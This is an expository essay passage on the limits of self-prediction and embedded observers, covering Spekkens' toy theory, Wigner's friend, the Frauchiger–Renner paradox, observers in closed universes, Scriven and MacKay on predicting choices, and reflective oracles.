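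Spekkens measures knowledge by counting yes-or-no questions. His simplest system has four states, so two well-chosen questions, such as "is it 1 or 2?" and "is it 1 or 3?", identify its state. The principle lets an observer know the answer to only one of them. An observer with maximal knowledge can therefore narrow the state down to one of six pairs: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 1 or 3, 2 or 4, 2 or 3, and 1 or 4. The system can also be described as a particle with two possible positions and two possible momenta. Each pair then corresponds to knowing the particle's position, its momentum or the sum of the two.

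Suppose an observer knows that the state is 1 or 2, then measures whether it is 1 or 3 and finds that it is. The state must have been 1 before the measurement. The principle permits this conclusion because it restricts only knowledge of the present. But if the measurement had not disturbed the system, the state would still be 1 and the observer would know it exactly, which the principle forbids. Spekkens infers that the measurement must disturb the system in an unknown way, so that afterwards the state may be either 1 or 3.

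In the particle world the reasoning goes in the opposite direction, and the limit on knowledge is derived from the disturbance. The law produces the disturbance, and the pointer's unknown momentum determines how large the disturbance is. For observers who have half of the initial information and half of the record, Fankhauser and colleagues recover exactly the states of knowledge that Spekkens allows.

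This matters for Rössler's hope of finding quantum effects in a classical world, because Spekkens' theory reproduces many of them. Its measurements can interfere with one another, nobody can copy an unknown state of knowledge, and it has a counterpart to quantum teleportation. When each position and momentum has an odd number of possible values, the theory matches a limited part of quantum mechanics called the *stabiliser subtheory*. However, Spekkens points out that it cannot reproduce the Kochen–Specker theorem or violations of Bell's inequalities. The particle world also has definite, local states, so its observers would not find these effects either.

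Spekkens assumes that nobody can know more than half, while Gonda and colleagues must instead assume that no pointer starts in a completely known state. Classical mechanics gives no reason for this. If someone could prepare a pointer whose position and momentum were both known to within a thousandth of a unit, the disturbance it caused would be uncertain by only about a thousandth, and knowing the pointer's state more precisely would reduce that uncertainty further. The model explains how partial ignorance of an instrument limits what one can learn with it, but not why that ignorance should be unavoidable.

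### Choices, other observers and background knowledge

Someone outside this model selects the interaction, much as Moore's experimenter selects the inputs to his machine, so the observers never choose what to measure. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, tried to put the choice inside Spekkens' theory by treating an agent's memory as a physical system. They found that such agents can do very little. For example, an agent cannot put a four-state system into "1 or 2" when its memory holds 0 and into "1 or 3" when its memory holds 1.

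In the particle world, an observer's memory cannot select whether the observer measures position or momentum, because the model's law is linear. Suppose a memory quantity *m* is 0 if the pointer should pick up the object's position *q* and 1 if it should pick up the momentum *p*. The pointer would then have to move by (1 − *m*)*q* + *mp*, which multiplies *m* by *q* and by *p*. A linear law can add constant multiples of quantities but cannot multiply one quantity by another. Ordinary mechanics includes forces that depend on such products, so this restriction comes from the model's simple law and need not apply to embedded observers in general.

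The model also contains only one observer at a time, so it does not cover how several observers could compare or combine their records. Hausmann and colleagues found no contradictions when physical agents in Spekkens' theory reason about one another's knowledge, but those agents differ from the observers in the particle world.

Finally, the observer's background knowledge is not part of its record. In the two-pointer example, the observer can work out the object's state from the readings 1, 1, 0 and 2 only if it knows that both pointers started at position 0, which one interacted first and how each interaction works. Gonda and colleagues assume the observer knows all of this but do not assign the knowledge to any particles, and the model does not describe the parts that would store it or do the subtraction.

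## Observers inside quantum systems

The observers in the particle world always hold one definite record, even if they can learn little from it. Quantum theory does not guarantee a definite record, because it allows a system to be in a *superposition*, a weighted sum of states that exclude one another. For example, an electron whose spin points right is in the state (up + down)/√2. The square of each weight is the probability of that result, so a measurement of vertical spin is equally likely to give up or down. Spin left is a different state, (up − down)/√2, with the same probabilities for vertical spin. Two systems are *entangled* if they share a superposition that neither has on its own. In the state (up, up + down, down)/√2, a measurement may find each electron up or down, but the two always agree.

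### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked what happens when an observer is part of such a superposition. His friend works in a sealed laboratory and measures the vertical spin of an electron that points right. She sees one result, perhaps up, and writes it down. Wigner stands outside and applies the Schrödinger equation to the laboratory and everything in it, including her. He obtains

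(up, "up" + down, "down")/√2,

where the words in quotation marks are the friend's record.

The two descriptions predict different results for an *interference test* that Wigner could, in principle, run. Call Wigner's state *plus*, and the same state with a minus sign between the terms *minus*. The test distinguishes plus from minus. If Wigner's description is right, the test always gives plus. If the friend's measurement left only (up, "up"), the test gives plus half the time, because (up, "up") equals (plus + minus)/√2. A single plus is consistent with both descriptions, but in the second case the probability of ten in a row is only 1 in 1,024.

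Nobody can run this test on a person, because a single air molecule leaving the laboratory with a trace of the record would destroy the interference it depends on. Physicists call this loss of interference through contact with the surroundings *decoherence*. Wigner originally thought that his friend's consciousness ended the superposition, but he later gave up the idea.

### A machine that predicts more about itself

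In 1983 the American philosopher of physics David Albert replaced Wigner's friend with an automaton and found that it could apparently make a prediction that Wigner could not. The automaton knows that the electron's spin initially points right. It measures the vertical spin and records "up". It also calculates, as Wigner does, that an interference test on itself and the electron would give "plus". It can therefore predict both that anyone who checks the electron will find it "up" and that anyone who runs the interference test will get "plus".

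No outside observer can be certain of both quantities, because they are incompatible, like position and momentum. An outsider who is certain of plus must give even odds on up and down. Albert concluded that an automaton can predict some combinations of facts about itself but not about other systems. *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* compares this with the way people can recognise the truth of a sentence that a formal system cannot prove, though it describes its argument as far from rigorous.

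The automaton predicts "plus" from the electron's starting state and the law, both of which Wigner also knows. It predicts "up" from its measurement, and the record of that result is the only information it has that Wigner lacks. Wigner cannot learn the result without spoiling the prediction of "plus". If the automaton sends it to him, his notebook becomes part of the superposition, and an interference test on the laboratory alone then gives plus only half the time. The automaton can tell him "I have a definite result" without affecting the test, because this message is the same for up and down.

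Nobody can check both predictions in one run either. Reading the record first makes the result of the interference test random. Running the interference test first gives the result "plus", but afterwards nothing in the laboratory shows whether the automaton's record has changed.

Whether the automaton knows both facts depends on what a measurement does. If measurements collapse superpositions, "up" is true, but the prediction of "plus" fails half the time. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur in separate branches, so "up" is true in only one branch and "plus" describes both branches together. The automaton has two true beliefs about a single situation only if it has one definite record in addition to the superposition. David Bohm's theory allows this, because its particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998)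 argues that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities in this way but cannot know both at the same time. Correctly predicting what a measurement would show is weaker than knowing a value the quantity has now.

### Subjective decoherence

Breuer's theorem on self-measurement led him to conclude that such machines may systematically mistake a superposition that includes themselves for a *mixture*. He called this *subjective decoherence*. In Wigner's example, the mixture would be a collection of laboratories, half in the state (up, "up") and half in (down, "down"). Breuer described what the friend can tell from inside using her *reduced state*, which gives the probabilities for every measurement on her alone. Her reduced state is half "up" and half "down" for both the superposition and the mixture.

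Only a joint measurement on the electron and the record, such as the interference test, reveals the difference. Mayburov points out that the friend cannot make this measurement from inside, at least not together with her measurement of vertical spin.

This does not explain why she sees one result. The mixture describes many laboratories, and in any single one her record is either "up" or "down". The superposition gives her a half-and-half reduced state, which differs from both. According to Mayburov, Breuer concluded that an apparatus could tell the two cases apart in a single run, so subjective decoherence does not explain collapse.

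Mayburov disagrees, because the apparatus can use a difference between two formulas only if some quantity it can measure takes different values. Suppose a quantity *G* of the apparatus had a definite value *g* in the superposition. In quantum theory, *G* acts on each term of a sum separately, so it must also have the value *g* when the record is simply "up" and when it is simply "down". *G* therefore cannot reveal a superposition. Mayburov infers that the apparatus must see one of the two results at random.

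The proof about *G* is sound, but the inference from it is too strong, because an apparatus that cannot detect a superposition might have one result or might have two successors with one result each, as in the many-worlds interpretation. The same reasoning applies even to the question "do you see one definite result?" The friend answers yes if she sees up and yes if she sees down, so she also answers yes in the superposition, and her answer is not evidence against it.

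Mayburov also assumes part of what he wants to explain. *Quantum Measurements and Information Restrictions in Algebraic QM* presents a version of his theory in which every state has two components. One follows the Schrödinger equation and describes the laboratory for Wigner, while the other represents the friend's information and jumps at random. This reconciles the two views, but only by adding the jumps as a postulate. He later tries to derive the jumps from the set of quantities available to the observer.

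### The Frauchiger–Renner argument

Wigner and his friend can each regard the other's description as incomplete. In 2018 the physicists Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner devised a thought experiment in which combining such descriptions produces a contradiction.

Anna, in one laboratory, tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. She sends an electron to Ben in a second laboratory, with spin down after heads and spin right after tails. Ben measures its vertical spin. For observers outside, the two laboratories are then in the state

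(heads, down + tails, down + tails, up)/√3.

Wendy now runs an interference test on Anna's laboratory, where plus is (heads + tails)/√2 and minus is (heads − tails)/√2. Will does the same to Ben's, where plus is (up + down)/√2 and minus is (up − down)/√2. Suppose Wendy gets minus. She can reason as follows:

1. Ben saw up. The terms with "down" contain heads + tails, which is plus, so they can never give her a minus.
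2. If Ben saw up, Anna's coin landed tails, because the state has no term with heads and up.
3. If the coin landed tails, Anna sent a spin pointing right. Ben's laboratory is then in the state (up + down)/√2, so Will must get plus.

Yet the full state gives a probability of 1/12 that Wendy and Will both get minus. Frauchiger and Renner trace the contradiction to three premises:

- *Universality*: quantum theory applies to everything, including the people who use it, and they may rely on any prediction that has probability 1.
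- *Consistency*: if Wendy is certain that Ben, using the same theory, is certain of something, she may be certain of it too.
- *Single outcomes*: nobody can be certain both that a measurement gave a result and that it gave a different one.

| Interpretation | Premise it gives up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Universality | Anna's and Ben's measurements end the superpositions that Wendy and Will rely on. |
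| Bohm's theory, applied to the whole universe | Universality | The wave for the whole universe guides the particles, so Anna cannot predict Will's result from hers alone. |
| Many worlds | Single outcomes | Every result occurs in some branch. |
| Relational quantum mechanics, QBism and a common reading of Copenhagen | Consistency | A result holds only for the observer who obtained it, so others cannot simply adopt it. |

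QBism treats quantum states as the personal degrees of belief of whoever uses the theory. The Copenhagen interpretation is a loose name for the views of Bohr and Heisenberg.

The third step is the most doubtful. Anna predicts from the tails branch alone, ignoring that Wendy is about to recombine it with the heads branch. If Wendy left the coin's record intact, Will would get minus only after heads, as Anna expects. Each step passes when checked separately, but Wendy's test destroys the coin record that connects them. The argument therefore shows that the valid conclusions of several internal observers cannot always be combined into a single description, not that quantum theory predicts contradictory data.

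### Can a single electron know anything?

Relational quantum mechanics counts every physical system as an observer. In 2021 the physicist Časlav Brukner asked whether an observer as small as an electron could know anything about another system. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, sets out the two premises of Brukner's proof:

- If the joint state is a sum of pairs, then the observer's state in each pair implies that the object is in the other state of that pair.
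- Different states of the object go with observer states that are perfectly distinguishable.

Suppose the joint state of the object and observer is (up, A + down, B)/√2, where A and B are states of the observer. The same state can be written as (right, C + left, D)/√2, with C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2. By the first premise, A implies that the object's spin is up, and C implies that the spin is right. The second premise then requires A and C to be perfectly distinguishable, but an observer in state C passes a test for A half the time, so at least one premise must be false.

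This argument also applies to a larger observer, because C still contains A. There must be a physical reason why A and B are the observer's records and C and D are not. Decoherence provides one for a notebook, because light and air keep carrying away information about which word is on the page. A lone electron has no such surroundings, so nothing determines whether it records vertical or horizontal spin. This question did not arise in the three-cell world, because a cell could only be 0 or 1.

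Carlo Rovelli, who founded relational quantum mechanics, and Andrea Di Biagio replied that the theory never attributed knowledge in this sense to electrons. If "knowing" means only being correlated, the second premise is unnecessary. If it means more, only systems with stable records know anything. Evans adds that whether a record is stable for us depends on how our bodies and instruments interact with the world.

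Jacques Pienaar raised a related problem the same year. If Wigner's choice of test determined which quantity his friend had measured, his decision would settle a fact about the past. Di Biagio and Rovelli deny that Wigner's result reveals what his friend measured.

### A universe with a single state

Unlike Wigner's laboratory, the universe has no outside where an observer could stand. Space may be *closed*, meaning finite but without an edge, like the surface of a ball. Calculations since 2019 suggest that a closed universe as a whole has only one quantum state. The dimension of a system's *Hilbert space* is the number of states that can be perfectly distinguished from one another, which is two for an electron's spin. A universe with dimension one could not hold even a single bit of information, although we evidently see more than that around us.

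One argument relies on *holography*, the principle that the boundary of a region with gravity encodes everything inside it. A closed universe has no boundary, so it has nothing to encode its contents. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, also review a more exact argument. The *overlap* of two states is 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable and 1 if they are the same. Put the overlaps of some candidate states in a square table *M*, and let Tr be the sum of the entries on its diagonal. All the candidates are really one state exactly when

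(Tr *M*)ⁿ = Tr(*M*ⁿ) for every whole number *n* above 0.

For two distinguishable states, *M* has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so with *n* = 2 the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. If the two states are the same, every entry of *M* is 1 and both sides are 4. To calculate the overlaps in a theory of gravity, physicists add up contributions from all the spacetimes that could connect the states. With overlaps calculated this way, the two sides are equal for any choice of states. Taken literally, this would mean that a universe with an observer in it is the same state as one without.

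### Putting the observer back

Harlow and colleagues keep the single state but propose a different rule for predictions made by an observer inside. They assume that the observer has a limited number of states, about e^*S*, where *S* is its entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, and that it holds stable records and is entangled with its surroundings. Before comparing two states of the universe, they copy the observer's record to an imaginary clone outside. The ban on copying unknown quantum states does not apply, because the possible records are known and distinguishable.

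A simplified version shows why this helps. Without the clone, the theory assigns each state of the universe a single number, say +1 or −1, and the overlap of two states is the product of their numbers. This product is never 0, so no two states are distinguishable. If the clone has four equally likely records, each state gets four numbers, and the overlap is the average of the four products. The lists +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, −1, +1, −1 give the products +1, −1, −1, +1, which average 0, so these two states are perfectly distinguishable.

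In the actual proposal, the numbers behave like random numbers, so states that should have no overlap still have a small one. With *K* equally likely records, this overlap is typically about 1/√*K*, or 0.03 for an observer with ten bits of memory. The number of distinguishable states is at most about *K*. For a human being, Harlow and colleagues estimate the errors at around e^(−10²⁴).

They consider such errors harmless because no observer can measure more precisely than its memory allows. An observer in a closed universe also cannot enlarge its memory without limit, because its gravity would eventually make the universe collapse. A theory of such a universe would then only need to be as exact as its inhabitants could ever check.

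In the same month, Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2025) proposed a different rule in *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view*. They include only spacetimes in which the observer exists continuously from the initial state to the corresponding final one. The number of states for the rest of the universe then depends on the strength of gravity rather than on the observer's memory, although memory still limits what the observer can learn.

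*The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (McBride, 2026) compares the two rules in a simple model of gravity with one dimension of space. Harlow and colleagues' rule gives roughly the smaller of e^*S* and e^(2*S*₀) states, where *S*₀ is the model's basic gravitational entropy. The rival rule gives about e^(*S* + 2*S*₀), including the observer's own states. With *S* = 10 and *S*₀ = 50, the counts are e¹⁰ and e¹¹⁰.

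Engelhardt, Gesteau and Harlow (2025), in *Observer complementarity for black holes and holography*, note that the second rule follows from the first if the observer's entropy is infinite. But Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, argues that the second rule sometimes leaves out the largest contribution, in which one universe vanishes and another appears by a quantum fluctuation. He concedes that such proposals are "still rather speculative".

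### What the outsider is missing

A closed universe can also be entangled with universes that have boundaries, so an outsider's findings can be compared with an insider's. Engelhardt and colleagues apply the observer rule to this case. An observer in the universes with boundaries finds that the matter there is entangled with nothing else and concludes that no closed universe exists, while an observer in the closed universe finds that the same matter is entangled with the closed universe. Unlike Wigner and his friend, the two can never meet to compare results. Higginbotham (2025), in *Helping observers in closed universes reach their full potential*, redefines the outsider's test and finds that it cannot rule out the closed universe.

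In *The baby universe is fine and the CFT knows it*, Antonini, Rath and colleagues (2025) compare the closed universe to a perfectly isolated laboratory. An outsider may be able to calculate the probabilities of an inhabitant's results, but cannot tell which result the inhabitant got. On this view, the single state reflects the outsider's lack of access, and the universe inside may be as rich as ours. The state would then not be a complete external description, unlike the description of the three-cell world.

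Others doubt that observers need a special rule. Nomura and Ugajin (2025), in *Nonperturbative Quantum Gravity in a Closed Lorentzian Universe*, obtain ordinary predictions from the fact that any physical observer sees only part of the universe. *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026) explains that averaging over the unseen part suppresses the errors. The size of the errors therefore depends mainly on how much the observer cannot see, rather than on how much it can remember. Liu (2025), in *Towards a holographic description of closed universes*, disputes the claim that there is only one state and describes large closed universes without mentioning observers.

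Zhao, who helped devise the first rule, has also changed her mind about part of it. *It from Bit* (Zhao, 2026) considers *de Sitter space*, a model universe whose expansion accelerates. She argues that the collection of all such universes, seen from outside, obeys only classical probability theory, and that quantum mechanics appears only for observers inside. If so, the rules of gravity don't need to change. She demonstrates this in a toy universe with one dimension, and acknowledges that the method may not be well defined in higher dimensions.

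*Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (Geng, 2026) argues that an observer can be any feature that distinguishes one place or time from another, so it need not be a person or have a memory. An uneven distribution of galaxies, for example, provides natural rods and clocks for describing everything else. Geng shows that entanglement with an outside system can serve the same purpose. If Geng is right, the physics returns because something in the universe serves as a reference for the rest, whether or not anything there records a result.

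## Predicting one's own choices

Wolpert's forecaster may predict every eclipse correctly, but she can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Philosophers found a similar limit in the 1950s and 1960s, when they asked whether anyone could predict a person's choice, and whether the person choosing could. Many hoped the answer would settle a question about determinism or free will.

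Suppose a woman will choose between porridge and prunes at eight tomorrow morning. A forecaster may fail to predict her choice because he lacks information, such as how hungry she will be. He may also have the information but too little time. If he starts at midnight and his computer needs two hours to simulate one hour of her life, he gets the result at four in the afternoon. Even with enough information and time, he may fail because she hears the forecast and changes her mind. Better instruments can supply missing information and faster computers can save time, but neither prevents the forecast from affecting her choice. Fankhauser and colleagues likewise list computational complexity and self-referential paradox as separate possible sources of an epistemic horizon.

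All three obstacles grow when the woman predicts herself. She would have to describe the same brain she is using to describe it, she can't fully simulate herself faster than real time, and she always knows her own forecast. Shortcuts help. For example, if she has eaten porridge every morning for ten years, she can predict tomorrow's breakfast without simulating anything.

### Popper's self-predicting machine

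In 1950 Popper argued that even in classical physics, a machine cannot predict all of its own future states. One of his arguments used the story of Tristram Shandy's autobiography, and another used Gödel's theorem. In the second, someone asks the machine at eleven o'clock whether, at noon, it will be able to settle a certain question about the consistency of all the information it then holds. Gödel proved that questions of this kind are undecidable, so Popper thought the machine could not predict its own answer. But an engineer could build the machine to print "error" whenever it is given a mathematical question, and its response at noon would then be easy to predict.

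Popper also considered giving the machine a complete description of its present state. Storing the description changes the machine's memory, so the description is immediately out of date, and storing a corrected one would change the memory again. This argument is better than the one from Gödel, but it does not cover every case, because a description can sometimes account for its own presence, as the program that prints its own text does.

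### Porridge or prunes

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied the argument about out-of-date descriptions to human choice. In his breakfast example, from *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, an observer knows every detail of a person's brain and everything that might influence it. If the brain is deterministic and the observer keeps quiet, he can forecast her choice correctly. If he shows her the forecast, her brain is no longer in the state from which he calculated it. If he tries to allow for the forecast's effect, he must also allow for the effect of the revised forecast, and so on without end.

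MacKay used this to distinguish voluntary from involuntary actions. Once a sneeze has gone far enough, telling someone that it is coming does not stop it. He held that telling someone a forecast of her voluntary choice invites her to choose again. He thought this was enough for moral responsibility, whether or not the brain is deterministic. Random events in the brain would not make a choice more her own, and might only affect which ideas occur to her.

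The regress does not prove that every forecast of a voluntary choice fails when the chooser hears it. If the woman likes porridge so much that she will choose it whatever anyone tells her, the forecast "porridge" is right even if she reads it first, and her choice is still voluntary.

MacKay's considered claim was about what the chooser has to believe. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) calls a forecast's claim on someone "unconditional" if accepting the theory and the data logically commits that person to accepting the forecast. The predicted date of the next eclipse has such a claim on everyone who accepts celestial mechanics. But suppose a woman choosing breakfast will have porridge if she believes the forecast "porridge", and prunes if she doubts it. She will be right either way, so the data don't oblige her to believe the forecast before she decides. An onlooker who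 knows that she will believe it, however, must accept it.

The porridge lover is still an exception, because her breakfast does not depend on what she believes about it. But MacKay's claim holds for a forecast of her complete brain state, since that state includes whether she believes the forecast.

### A chooser who defies every forecast

MacKay allowed that a secret forecast could be right, but Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that sometimes even a secret forecast cannot be. He began with unannounced forecasts that defeat themselves. For example, if an insurer refuses to cover a bad driver, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully.

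Scriven then considered a chooser whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. Suppose porridge is worth 8 to her, prunes 5, and surprising the predictor another 4. If he predicts porridge, she takes prunes and gets 9 instead of 8. If he predicts prunes, she takes porridge and gets 12. She will defy any forecast if surprise is worth more to her than the largest difference in value between the alternatives. Scriven also assumed that she knows all the predictor's data and can calculate anything he can. If the data implied that she would choose porridge, she could work this out and take prunes. The predictor therefore cannot correctly infer her choice from his data, even if he keeps his prediction secret.

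Scriven noted that someone choosing among *n* alternatives can falsify at most *n* − 1 different forecasts of her choice. If the only options are porridge and prunes, and two people predict different ones, one of them will be right.

Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that a sufficiently well-informed forecast would leave a person no power to do the opposite. A predictor guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten guesses, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one announcement that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

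In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out a gap in the argument about secret forecasts. The argument requires both people to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including her calculation about him, while she has to duplicate his calculation. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other takes. If he takes 1,000 steps, she needs 1,001, but then he would have needed 1,002. No pair of numbers satisfies both requirements, so they cannot both finish.

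Every chooser may thus be predictable by someone with enough computing power, and every predictor may be evaded by some chooser with enough computing power of her own. Scriven's argument requires a single chooser who can evade every predictor. Giving her unlimited time does not help, because a predictor could also have unlimited time, and then neither would ever finish. His argument about secret forecasts therefore gets no further than the second obstacle in the breakfast example, the lack of time.

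Computing power stops mattering if the predictor has to reveal his forecast. If he must announce it at seven and she eats at eight, she can listen and then do something else. A very simple machine can do the same. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a green light when someone enters the forecast "red" and a red light when someone enters "green". The photon experiment that Wani and colleagues proposed works in the same way.

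### Determinism without a predictor

The box is deterministic. Suppose the forecaster always enters "red" when he cannot find a forecast that will come true. An outsider who knows this rule and the box's wiring can write "green" in a notebook and be right. The forecaster can also work out that he will enter "red" and the box will flash green, but he cannot enter "green" without making that forecast false.

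Scriven went too far when he concluded that the predictor's information cannot imply the correct choice, because facts can imply a result even if a particular person cannot draw the conclusion and act on it without changing the result. Scriven did not think he had refuted determinism, though. He held that an event can still be explained exactly after it happens, and that people should stop defining determinism as predictability.

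Izolda Takács disagrees, arguing that the paradox shows determinism to be self-contradictory. She considers this a far stronger objection than the one from quantum mechanics. Her argument counts against what Popper called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that a predictor could forecast any event as precisely as required, even from inside the system. It does not count against the claim that the state of the world and the laws together fix what happens next, because the red and green box satisfies that claim and still makes every forecast entered into it wrong.

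Ismael gives two reasons why determinism does not guarantee a "natural oracle", a part of the universe that can predict the whole future from its knowledge of the past. One concerns information. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines a later event only if we add that the list is complete, because something left off it might interfere. Nobody inside the universe can observe that the list is complete. Relativity strictly limits what might interfere, but the information comes too late. To determine what happens here one second from now, a predictor needs to know the present state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a second. News from the edge of that region takes a full second to arrive, when the event is already happening.

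Ismael's other reason is that a prediction made inside the world is one of the causes in that world. If the past affects the box's lights only through the forecast, nobody can calculate the colour without first settling what the forecast will be. In elections and on the stock market, people act on one another's forecasts, so a forecast can greatly change the outcome it predicts.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox gives no reason to deny that natural oracles are possible. They compare it with someone who claims to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs for breakfast, and adds that you will decide against eggs once you hear this. Nobody needs a theory of space and time to explain why the two claims can't both be true. They are right about the box, because anyone who knows which forecast went in can predict its colour without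 surveying the universe. The forecaster therefore doesn't fail for lack of information. An oracle and such a box could exist in the same universe as long as the oracle never had to give the box a true forecast. Ismael's argument about light signals is a separate reason to doubt that such an oracle could exist.

None of this settles whether people are free. A box with two lights is as hard to predict as Scriven's chooser when it receives the prediction as input, and nobody thinks it has free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* adds that people who find determinism alarming are troubled by the "strings of physical necessity" that tie their actions to the distant past, not by whether a demon actually predicts them.

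### Decisions as forecasts

Some questions about oneself are impossible to get wrong. If someone asks a computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays is correct. Ismael compares a decision to such an answer. Whatever the woman decides about breakfast, "this is what I am deciding" is true, so evidence does not constrain her answer, and she can give the one whose consequences she prefers. Her decision then becomes evidence about what she will eat. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going for a walk", since both are statements about one's own future. On Ismael's account, "I'm going for a walk" expresses an intention because making the statement helps bring about the walk.

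The physicist Seth Lloyd offers a different explanation of why people feel free. He treats a person as a computer and argues that no general method can predict her decision with less work than the decision itself requires. Ismael objects that a faster method would make no difference, because the person could take its result into account and decide otherwise. This is true of anyone who wants to defy the result, but someone with no such wish could use a faster method to learn what she would have decided without having to deliberate. Lloyd's argument explains why she usually has no such method, so the two accounts describe different obstacles to predicting one's own choices and can both be right.

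### Forecasts that stay true when announced

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be right even though people react to it. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote. Some voters like to support the underdog, so the announcement makes the actual share 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the pollster announces 0.8, the candidate gets 0.4, and if he announces 0.4, the candidate gets 0.6. The forecast is self-consistent if

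*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.533. If the pollster announces 53.3 per cent, the candidate gets 53.3 per cent.

MacKay's observer, who keeps allowing for the effect of his latest forecast, would also converge on this number. Starting from 0.8, he gets 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525, and the error halves each time, though the process never ends. It doesn't always converge. If the actual share were 1 − *p*, he would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although announcing 0.5 would still be right.

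A self-consistent forecast must exist whenever the outcome is a continuous function of the announced forecast *p*, so that small changes in *p* cause only small changes in the outcome. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when *p* is 0, or above it when *p* is 1. The outcome and the forecast must therefore be equal for some *p* from 0 to 1, because a continuous curve cannot get from one side of a line to the other without crossing it.

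Scriven objected that real voters may not react so smoothly. Suppose 55 per cent would vote for a candidate, but 10 per cent of the electorate will desert him if a forecast shows him winning. He will get 55 per cent after any forecast up to 50 per cent, and 45 per cent after any higher forecast, so no forecast can be right. If only 3 per cent would desert him, announcing 52 per cent would be correct. Scriven also pointed out that the pollster must know two things the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without the forecast and how they react to it. A single rich voter who commissioned the same research could falsify a forecast of the exact number of votes.

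There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. If everyone hears that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast that it will survive would keep it open. Since either forecast would come true, the forecaster cannot choose between them from the facts about the depositors, and his choice partly decides what will happen.

The box flashes green if the forecast is "red" and red if the forecast is "green", so neither forecast can be correct. Like the function δ in the diagonal argument, the box has no fixed point. A box that takes probabilities as forecasts can have one. Suppose someone enters the probability *p* that a modified box will flash green, and the box then flashes green with probability 1 − *p*. The forecast *p* = ½ is correct, because 1 − *p* is then also ½.

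Scriven thought that a contrary agent could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily. If the predictor says that she will do something *r* per cent of the time, she does it 100 − *r* per cent of the time. But this rule fails when *r* is 50, because she then does what he predicted. She could defy that forecast too by doing the thing every time she hears "50 per cent". Her reaction would then jump at one half, as the voters' reaction does, and no forecast would be self-consistent. Probabilities therefore help only if her reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, or if she chooses at random at the point where it would otherwise jump.

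### Reflective oracles

The same difficulty arises when computer programs try to predict one another. If programs A and B each simulate the other, every simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way around this for programs that may use random numbers. In the theory of computing, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot settle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

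Every question has the form "is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* is a program that outputs 0 or 1, and *p* is a fraction. The rule for the answers is:

| Probability that *M* outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| greater than *p* | always yes |
| less than *p* | always no |
| exactly *p* | yes or no, possibly at random |

The oracle makes a fresh random choice each time a program asks, and the chance of a yes may be any number from 0 to 1. A program can narrow down the probability that it or another program will output 1 by asking about one threshold after another. Each question can halve the remaining range, so 20 questions can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

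The contrarian program queries the oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

- If *x* is less than ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, so *x* would have to be 1.
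- If *x* is greater than ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, so *x* would have to be 0.
- If *x* is ½, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer.

Only a probability of ½ is consistent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with the equivalent of a fair coin toss. Other contrarian programs can require a biased coin. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must say yes 70 per cent of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

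The program cannot make the prediction wrong by treating a probability of exactly ½ as a special case. It can only compare its probability with thresholds, and the answer is random when the threshold is ½, so it cannot determine with certainty that the probability is exactly ½. A printed forecast lacks this protection because anyone can read "50 per cent" and react to it.

The oracle has to be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another, which is harder to show than consistency for a single program. Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle as a list of numbers, giving the probability of a yes to each question. Any such list, even a wrong one, determines the probability that each program outputs 1. Those probabilities determine which answers would have been correct. A reflective oracle is a list that agrees with the correct answers it determines,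 so it is a fixed point.

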